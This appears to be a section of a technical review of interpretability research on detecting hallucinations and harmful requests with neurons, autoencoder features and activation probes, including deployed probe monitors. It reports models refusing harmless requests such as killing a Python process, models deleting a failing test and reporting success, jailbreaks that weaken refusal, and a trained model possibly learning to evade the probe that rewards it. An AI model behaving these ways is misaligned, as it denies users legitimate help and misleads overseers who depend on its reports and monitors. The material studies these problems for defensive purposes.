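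Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure with stricter labels on two 4-billion-parameter Google models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma. Detection still worked using between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons, with AUROCs from 0.61 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones.

The particular neurons turned out to be replaceable, though. Of the 22 that the classifiers chose in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. When the researchers refitted the classifier on random resamples of the same data, the average overlap between the resulting lists was between 0.45 and 0.69. (The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten that share six neurons have an overlap of 0.43.)

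The L1 penalty explains this instability. Suppose neurons A and B always make the same contribution, and good predictions require a combined weight of 2. The classifier could give all the weight to A, all of it to B, or 1 to each. All three options give the same predictions and the same penalty of $2\lambda$, so small quirks in the data can determine which neuron is selected. An L2 penalty, which uses the squares of the weights, would be $4\lambda$ if one neuron had all the weight and $2\lambda$ if they shared it equally, so it favours sharing. When Cavus and colleagues used L2 instead, at most a quarter of the original H-neurons were among the highest-ranked neurons.

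A neuron can predict an error while contributing little to it. Suppose 100 neurons are always active together and each adds one point to a false answer's score. A classifier can predict the error well from any one of them, but switching that neuron off lowers the score only from 100 to 99. A predictive neuron may even contribute nothing. If weak recall separately causes both the false answer and the neuron's activity, switching the neuron off won't change the answer.

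The intervention results fit this explanation better than the idea that hallucinations start in H-neurons. Switching off these neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues treat these small, statistically significant changes as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect. But if H-neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have made the models more accurate. They counted refusals as wrong, so part of the drop could come from the models refusing more often.

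Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found even smaller effects in three other models. Setting the H-neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. They concluded that H-neurons are useful markers of hallucination but that its causes are spread over many more neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether classifiers trained on one subject work on another. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.78 on the same subject and only 0.56 on a different one. The trivia classifier from Cavus and colleagues did better, scoring 0.87 on biomedical questions. This is probably because Cavus and colleagues moved between sets of factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi moved between very different tasks, including trivia, legal reasoning, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code. Most people wouldn't call an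 overlooked security flaw a hallucination, but a company that uses one model for all these tasks can't rely on one small set of neurons to catch the model's mistakes.

The signal can even be specific to one part of a reference. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write 108,000 academic references from memory and checked each part against a database and the web. Author names were usually the least accurate part. Even Qwen2.5-32B, one of the better models, got the authors right in only 13% to 16% of its references. In Qwen, probes trained to detect errors in one part of a reference, such as the title, had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which is close to guessing.

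This study also provides the best evidence that neurons can influence hallucination as well as indicate it. It selected neurons with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties and kept those that the classifier chose consistently, which addresses the instability that Cavus and colleagues found. Suppressing these neurons made the references more accurate, and amplifying them made the references worse. Switching off random neurons did not improve them. The better selection method may explain why this worked when other attempts failed, or citation errors may depend on fewer neurons than errors in general. Applying the same selection method to trivia would help decide between these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

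### Detecting and steering with autoencoder features

Features might be better markers than neurons if their meanings are clearer. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a detector from 100 of the 131,072 features in each layer's sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

The researchers first chose which layers to search for features. At each layer, they averaged the features of true answers and measured the squared distance from this average to the features of other answers. In the first 23 layers, false answers were hardly further away than true ones. Over the next 13 layers, the gap grew about twentyfold, so the researchers searched there. They call this increase a "phase transition".

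They then scored each feature by how much it favoured the wrong answer over the right one. Let $s_i$ be the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction, and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ the stored vectors with which the model scores the two answer tokens. The feature's score is

$$C_i = s_i \, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

If each unit of a feature's activation raises the wrong token's score by 0.5 and lowers the right token's by 0.25, an activation of 4 gives the feature a score of $4 \times 0.75 = 3$. The researchers selected the 100 features with the highest average scores and trained a logistic regression on them. They needed the right answers only to select the features and train the regression, so the detector can run without those answers.

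On new questions from the collection used for training, the detector had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best of eight existing methods, which uses full activation vectors. On TriviaQA, which the detector hadn't trained on, its lead shrank to 0.80 against 0.79. The choice of features mattered more than the choice of layers. With random features from the same layers, the scores fell to 0.76 and 0.68. Using all 42 layers and more features gave 0.91 and 0.79, so the phase transition adds little to detection.

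Some of the features seem to correspond to recognisable mistakes. One was most active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993, and another when it confused scientists such as Newton and Einstein. The researchers say the features drive these errors, but $C_i$ measures only a feature's direct contribution to the answer's score, not its effects through later layers. Suppressing the features would test the claim, but the researchers left that experiment for future work.

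In the 2026 paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tried to alter hallucination in Qwen3.6-27B through its features. Following Ferrando and colleagues, Vicentino looked for features that distinguish known names from unknown ones. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not change how well the model chose when to decline. Switching off the 200 most relevant features had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones.

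Switching off the 200 features made the model invent more. When Vicentino had Claude check the answers about known names, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The experiment would still count as a success by the usual standards. The comparison with random features showed that these 200 mattered, but not that changing them would help, so researchers also need to check whether the answers are true.

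Steering works better in some models. When *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the experiment of strengthening Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature, the model declined 316 of 400 questions, up from 132. The extra refusals are useful only if they are mainly for questions the model would have got wrong.

### Probes on whole activations

A probe can use the whole residual stream without choosing neurons or features in advance. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives token $i$ the probability

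$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the residual stream vector at that token, which the model computes anyway, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

In Vicentino's study, a linear probe scored 0.89 and the best autoencoder feature scored 0.81, but the test was too small to rule out chance. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire employees, also lists hallucination among the tasks on which autoencoder features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. HalluSAE's results favor autoencoder features. With mixed evidence on performance, the autoencoder's main advantage may be that people can look up what its features mean.

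In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, in answers several paragraphs long. Such answers often mix true and false claims. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can flag it as soon as the model writes it.

To get training labels, the researchers asked models thousands of questions that call for many specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each entity in the answers as supported or not. These labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84%. In a separate test, the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

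Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the mistake may be just the last two digits. The researchers therefore scored each entity by its highest-scoring token and gave the accuracy of this score more weight as training went on. They also trained a stronger version, the LoRA probe, which makes small adjustments to the model's weights to make errors easier to detect.

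### Comparing probes with semantic entropy

The best-known detection method that needs only the model's output is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. It samples several answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

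Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthplace ten times. If every answer means Lyon, whether it is worded "Lyon" or "in Lyon", the answers form one group and the entropy is 0. If five answers name Lyon, three Paris and two Nice, the entropy is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. The method needs no training or access to activations, but it takes several runs per question. It also can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0.

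Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long answers and compared it with their probes. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Task | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did better on every task, including medicine and mathematics, which they were not trained on. Their lead on long answers is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so a probe could score higher by reproducing Claude's mistakes. Simple output-based methods also did well in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On trivia, the model's uncertainty about the next token scored 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe, and on mathematics semantic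 entropy matched the linear probe.

Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. A company could therefore use an open model to check a closed model's answers. But this result also limits what a probe can explain. When a probe on Llama flags an error in text that Mistral wrote, it has no access to the process that led Mistral to make the error. It must be using something Llama computes when it processes the text, such as a sign that a name and a date don't belong together. Probes may do much the same with a model's own answers, in which case they are better suited to finding errors than to explaining what caused them.

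### When most flagged claims are true

Even with an AUROC of 0.90, most warnings can be false alarms if false claims are rare. If a share $r$ of the claims is false, and the detector catches a share $t$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the true ones, the share of flagged claims that are false is

$$\frac{rt}{rt + (1 - r)f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the false claims and also flags 10% of the true ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 135 claims, of which only 40 are false. The result changes a lot with $r$:

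| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of true and false answers, as the H-Neurons and HalluSAE studies did. The first row reflects that balance, but a good model answering ordinary questions may be closer to the last two. As models become more accurate, a detector has to improve to keep its warnings as trustworthy as before.

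The detector in this example is slightly better than the best real ones on long answers. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of invented entities, and the linear probe caught 65%. They also tried stopping the model and making it decline whenever a probe's score got too high. On a set of hard factual questions, the model normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical.

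### Training a model with a probe as the reward

A developer could instead use the signal to train the model to make fewer errors. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues train a model's weights to reproduce the effect of steering it towards admitting ignorance, so developers don't need to monitor and steer it during use.

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire used probes to compute the reward for training Gemma 3 12B by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring factual claims normally requires people or a strong model with web search, which is expensive. The researchers estimated that using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. Computing the rewards with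 probes cost about $3,800.

While Gemma writes a long answer, one probe finds the individual claims and another estimates the probability that each is false. If that probability is high enough, the system prompts Gemma in a separate conversation to choose whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and to write a suitable response. During training, a third probe scores the retractions and a fourth scores the corrections. All four probes were trained on Gemini's judgements. The original Gemma also checks that the response is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores.

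When the trained model is in use, the two monitoring probes keep running. For each claim they flag, the system samples 32 responses, picks the best according to the reward probes and inserts it into the answer before Gemma continues. Altogether this reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. If the original made 100 false claims, the full system would leave about 42:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed, out of 100 |
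|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors by itself | 10 |
| Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions resolve errors directly | 13 |

Without its probes, the trained model hallucinates only 10% less than before training, so most of the benefit comes from a monitor that has to keep running while the model is in use. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original Gemma hallucinated about 31% less, so roughly half of the improvement doesn't depend on the training. The insertions themselves have a large effect. Once an answer contains an admission of error, Gemma apparently writes the rest more carefully, but the researchers don't yet know why.

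The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The 85% figure is high partly because the test questions ask for long, detailed answers, which tend to contain many errors. It would be lower on questions the model answers well. Of the errors the monitor caught, Gemma corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

### Side effects and evasion

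Without insertions, the trained Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so it was not reducing hallucinations just by saying less. With insertions, it made 59.1. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed, except for a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In rare cases, repeated or severe insertions caused the rest of an answer to break down. These side effects are mild compared with the loss of half the correct answers in Obeso and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different kinds of questions.

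A more serious concern is that training against a detector may teach the model to make the same false claims with activations that the detector misses. The reward would then rise even though the model still hallucinated, and the developer would no longer have a working detector.

Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which reads the trained model's text, so the trained model can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write corrections that fool the probe, but Gemini, using web search, found that the share of successful corrections and retractions rose during training. If the model had mainly learned to fool the probe, that share should have stayed flat or fallen. The reward probes also picked equally good responses whether they read the original model's activations or the trained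 model's, so training doesn't seem to have damaged the signal.

This is good evidence for one 12-billion-parameter model after 360 training steps. Gemini provided the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the model may have learned to make errors that Gemini misses, and the tests would not reveal this. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand. They also acknowledge that with more training, evading the probe could become easier for the model than telling the truth.

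## How models recognise harmful requests and harmful text

Harmful requests are easier to label than false claims, since a person can usually see that a message asks for help with a crime. To build a detector of false claims, researchers first need someone to check thousands of facts. But a signal that separates harmful messages from harmless ones could stand for several things.

A model could separately represent the harmfulness of a subject, the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse. Asking how to poison a neighbour is a harmful request about a harmful subject, and the model should refuse. A student who asks how detectives caught a famous poisoner raises the same subject, but the request is harmless. When a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, neither the subject nor the request is harmful, yet some models refuse. A probe trained only on requests for poison and requests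 for cake recipes might be detecting any of the three.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

In 2024, researchers found that adding a single direction to the residual stream makes many open models refuse, as *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* recounts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested the common assumption that this direction also measures how harmful a request is. They sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds.

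The model sometimes accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones. In these cases, its activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request, so the activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other accepted requests.

The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction from the average activations at the end of the request:

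$$d_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Steering along either this direction or the refusal direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show whether the two directions had different meanings. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no.

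| Steering along | Answer to a harmless request | Answer to "Could this cause harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| The harmfulness direction | Refusal | "Certainly" |
| The refusal direction | Refusal | Usually still "No" |

Models use "Certainly" when they agree to help, so the harmfulness direction would have made the word less likely if it only promoted the language of refusal. This is good evidence that the direction represents harmfulness, because few other explanations predict that the same intervention would cause a refusal in one case and an agreeable word in the other.

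The distinction matters for diagnosis because some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained strong. Training a model to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal almost unchanged. In these cases, the model still encodes the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, much as the Bielik models answered questions about names that their activations marked as unfamiliar.

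Refusal also seems to depend on only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) swapped moral information between runs of OLMo, starting with one direction for harm and gradually adding others. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusals stopped growing after the first direction. The study also found that GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, could register harm and still abandon a refusal.

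Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along 11 directions and sorted the resulting refusals into five kinds, such as those that cite the model's inability to act. The most common kind depended on the direction. Some experiments can't detect such differences because they count any answer containing a stock phrase as a refusal. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026), for example, uses a list of ten phrases, including "I cannot" and "I apologize".

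If a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, one possible repair is to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model to do this throughout the prompt and the response, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. Any extra safety training might do the same, so the result supports the diagnosis only if coupling the directions works better than ordinary safety training on the same examples.

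### From particular harms to a refusal

Zhao and colleagues identified two signals but not the steps that produce them. Lindsey and colleagues traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. Haiku therefore has to consider the two substances together to recognise the danger.

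To look for a general pattern, the researchers computed attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful requests. Several dozen features were repeatedly influential. Some represented particular dangers, such as software backdoors, and were mostly active on the kind of ordinary text used in pre-training. These features fed into others that were active on many kinds of harmful request, typically in chats, and that promoted a refusal.

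Transcoders trained only on pre-training text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pre-training, and that later training connects them to a general "harmful request" feature. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports compatible evidence. Before safety training, the closest thing to a refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the eventual one, which is weak but about twice the chance level.

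This structure suggests where a refusal can go wrong. In one example from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a model refused a prompt about hugging, and the most influential feature was for sexual content. The model had misidentified the subject, so a developer could look for what activated that feature rather than change the refusal mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a refusal that came too late. Haiku immediately refused a direct request for dangerous instructions, but when a user disguised the request, it gave a sentence of information before refusing to continue. In the direct version, features for the dangerous subject and features for asking how to make something together activated the "harmful request" features. In the disguised version, they did not combine until Haiku had restated the request in its own answer. By then it was in the middle of a sentence,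 and its tendency to finish that sentence competed with the refusal.

When the researchers tested this explanation by activating a feature for the specific dangerous request earlier in the answer, the "harmful request" features also became active. This supports the claim that recognition was the missing step. But the graph did not show why the step was missing, because it omits inactive features. Searching by hand, the researchers found two relevant features at only about 30% and 10% of their levels in the direct version. The timing of the refusal also depended on attention, which the graph can't explain. These results all come from one prompt.

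Haiku recognised the harm late, whereas in the failures Zhao and colleagues described, the models recognised it and still complied. Coupling harmfulness to refusal can't help until the model has recognised the harm. For the same reason, a monitor that checks only the user's request could miss a case like Haiku's, but one that keeps checking as the model writes has a better chance of catching it.

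### Neurons changed by safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons through which safety training works. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then trained each model further to prefer harmless answers. This safety training could only rescale activations, so each neuron kept its original weights and the researchers could compare it before and after.

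They ran both versions of a model on the same text and measured how much each neuron's activation differed. If $a_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$, and there are $T$ tokens, the neuron's change score is

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T} \sum_t \left(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\right)^2}$$

They selected the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model, or 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

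A neuron can change a lot without making answers any safer, so the researchers also tested the effect of the selected neurons. Ordinary activation patching looks at one predicted token, but whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole text. They therefore patched the model again for every token it wrote:

1. They run the safety-trained version on the text so far and save the activations of the selected neurons.
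2. They run the earlier version on the same text, replacing its activations in those neurons with the saved ones.
3. They add the token that the earlier version predicts to the text, and repeat.

A separate model scored the answers for harm, with lower scores for safer answers. These are the results on two sets of test prompts, with the share of the improvement calculated from the scores:

| Model and test | Before safety training | With patched neurons | After safety training | Share of the improvement |
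|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the NeurIPS 2025 version of this work, reports that patching about 5% of neurons restores over 90% of safety performance. The scores in the table show a somewhat smaller effect, at least on HarmBench, but it is still large. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

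The list of neurons was also stable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the lists overlapped by more than 95%. The lists of H-neurons overlapped much less, probably because Chen and colleagues' method ranks each neuron separately and keeps 20,000 instead of a handful.

However, the experiment locates the effect of safety training without explaining it. The tokens that the top neurons promote have no obvious connection with safety. Some neurons promote words about food, and others promote conjunctions or closing brackets. Chen and colleagues say they don't know how the neurons make answers safer. Patching also isn't a practical way to fix an unsafe model, because it takes activations from a model that is already safe.

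The same neurons also affect how helpful a model is. About 15,000 of them were among the neurons that changed most in both harmlessness training and helpfulness training. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations in the safety-trained Llama 2 with those from the helpfulness-trained one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3, but its harm score rose by 9.7. The reverse swap lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. This may partly explain why safety training can make a model less helpful, and changing these neurons to improve either harmlessness or helpfulness is likely to worsen the other.

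The figure of 5% depends on the method. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 1% of neurons are consistently crucial when a model handles harmful requests. Training that targets these neurons cut a harmfulness score from 65.5 to 2.0 in Llama 3 8B and from 70.8 to 4.5 in Mistral 7B. These scores are meaningful only alongside a count of needless refusals. *Who Transfers Safety?* describes an even smaller group of neurons that affect refusals in several languages.

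### A dictionary of harmful subjects

Because safety neurons promote such ordinary words, they do little to show which harm a model has recognised. To identify specific harms, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They published explanations of 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

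To find features for a specific harm, the researchers used 10,000 pairs of texts. In each pair, a language model had rewritten a text to remove one concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. For example, it turned an abusive question into "What is the problem with your behavior?" The researchers kept a feature if more than 75% of the texts that activated it contained the concept and it was active on more than 20% of the texts with the concept. A feature active on 300 of 1,000 insults and 50 of the rewritten versions would pass both tests, because about 86% of the texts that activate it are insults and it is active on 30% of the insults.

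The number of safety features depended heavily on how many features an autoencoder could use at once. The table compares five autoencoders trained on the same layer:

| Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The autoencoder that reconstructed the activations best had no features that passed. Developers who choose an autoencoder by its reconstruction error, a common measure of quality, could therefore end up with one that is useless for diagnosing harmful output. This may be because harmful subjects are rare in the training text, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most activations well without giving each one its own feature.

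The explanations are also fairly rough. The researchers tested each one by having a language model use it to predict where the feature would be active. For explanations written by DeepSeek-R1, the best of three models at writing them, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.33. About 80% of the explanations scored above 0.2, which the researchers consider good enough for people to interpret.

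In one case study, Weng and colleagues asked Qwen about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites. Three features were generally active when the model identified a site as pornographic. But Qwen confidently classified OnlyFans as an adult site while all three were almost inactive. Either other features were responsible, or Qwen associates the site with explicit content in a different way. A monitor that relied on those three features would have missed OnlyFans.

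Weng and colleagues also compared a request about exploiting a child that Qwen refused with a version it answered. In the refused version, features for family relationships, payment and sex led to features for trafficking and sexual exploitation in later layers. In the answered version, one of the trafficking features fell from 0.62 to zero and others became much weaker. This looks like the failure in Haiku, with the parts of the request present but not combined. The evidence is weaker, though, because Weng and colleagues mostly observed the features without changing them. They steered a few, with effects that matched the explanations, but describe their evidence as largely correlational.

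### Detecting harm on unfamiliar data

People can word requests for dangerous help in many ways, so a detector has to work on requests unlike its training examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detectors of harmful intent work on kinds of prompts they weren't trained on. Detectors based on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which the researchers found were very effective and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders.

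One likely reason is that a detector based on features loses whatever information the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The autoencoder also learns its features without information about harmful intent, whereas researchers train a probe specifically to detect it.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. On this view, Safe-SAIL and DeepMind's negative result are compatible. An autoencoder might reveal that a model distinguishes several kinds of violent request that nobody had thought to label, and researchers could then train a probe for each kind.

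Developers can build detectors from a model's own neurons without a dictionary or labels. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a kind of harm, based on the texts that activate each neuron, an automated description of it, and the words it makes more likely. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful for a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected labelled examples.

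Shone and Dunlap also steered models with the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, and this worked about as well as trained steering methods. That is a fairly low standard, because when Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of controlling two sizes of Gemma 2, putting instructions in the prompt worked best and fine-tuning came second. Instructions can't replace steering for testing what a neuron does, but a developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour should probably try them first.

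Other detectors have also worked reasonably well on new data. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,500 safety neurons, using one collection of harmful prompts. On four other collections, it predicted whether a model was about to write something harmful with an average accuracy of 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. That was one of Latent Guard's best results. Across all the jailbreaks they tested, Zhao and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to or better than Llama Guard's.

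In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. They used only synthetic training examples, but report an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the same conversations. The studies in this section used different data and different definitions of harm, so we can't tell from their scores which detector is best.

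### Probes in deployed safeguards

Probes appeal to companies mainly because they need little computation. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, one for each number in the residual stream. Monitoring with a second model of the same size would take roughly 8 billion, or two million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues report a similar saving of six orders of magnitude.

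In research from 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. A detector made by retraining only the main model's last layer outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. Anthropic also found that probes work well as a first stage, with a more compute-intensive classifier checking only what the probe flags.

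An example with invented numbers shows why two stages are so useful. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A probe catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, while a larger classifier catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Safeguard | Requests the large classifier reads | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
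|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 95 | 19,998 |
| Large classifier alone | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 20,093 | 90 | 200 |

The two stages together miss five more harmful requests than either would alone, but they flag far fewer harmless ones, and the large classifier runs on only 2% of the traffic. In practice, both stages will often misclassify the same confusing requests, so there would be more than 200 false alarms.

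Google has deployed probes that detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them and finds that combining probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier is accurate and takes little compute. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes that deploying monitors that read activations is increasingly urgent. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more.

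As with false claims, detection doesn't require knowing the cause. A probe that catches enough misuse with few enough false alarms is a good safeguard whether it responds to the harmfulness of a request, its subject or a style of writing that often goes with bad intentions. But developers who don't know what a probe responds to can't easily predict when it will fail, so they have to test it on every kind of input users might send.

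Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed worse when moved from short texts to long ones. Suppose a probe gives harmful tokens a score of 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1, and a text contains 20 harmful tokens. The average score is 0.26 if the text has 100 tokens, but 0.10 if it has 10,000, almost the same as for a harmless text. Using the highest score instead of the average causes more false alarms in long texts. If one harmless token in 10,000 gets a high score by accident, about 1% of harmless 100-token texts would be flagged, compared with 63% of harmless 10,000-token texts. Kramár and colleagues designed several new kinds of probe to handle long texts.

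## Unhelpful answers: needless refusals, faked work and failed tasks

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The model might refuse because the request mentions killing a process. It might delete the failing test and report success, or it might make an honest attempt but try to open a file that doesn't exist. None of these responses helps the programmer, but their causes have little in common. A promise to fix unhelpful answers is therefore too vague to test as a whole, and researchers have to test each kind separately. They have evidence from inside models on needless refusals, faked work and failed agent tasks.

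### Where needless refusals come from

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that models learn needless refusals from the harmful examples in their safety training. One such example is a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Developers train the model to refuse it, but most of its wording is harmless, including "can you help me" and "create a video". The model may learn to associate these phrases, which the researchers call refusal triggers, with refusing too.

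To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. They then gave safety training to a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses requests. Afterwards it refused 71% of the rewritten requests, up from 4%. When GPT-4o reworded these requests to be less like the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45%. Llama 2's activations were also closer to those for the triggers on harmless requests it refused than on those it answered.

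That similarity is only a correlation, and changing the training data was a stronger test. Safety training usually mixes harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones, so that the model keeps answering the latter. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 that contained the triggers:

| Llama 3 test | Before safety training | With ordinary examples | With trigger examples |
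|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database questions refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
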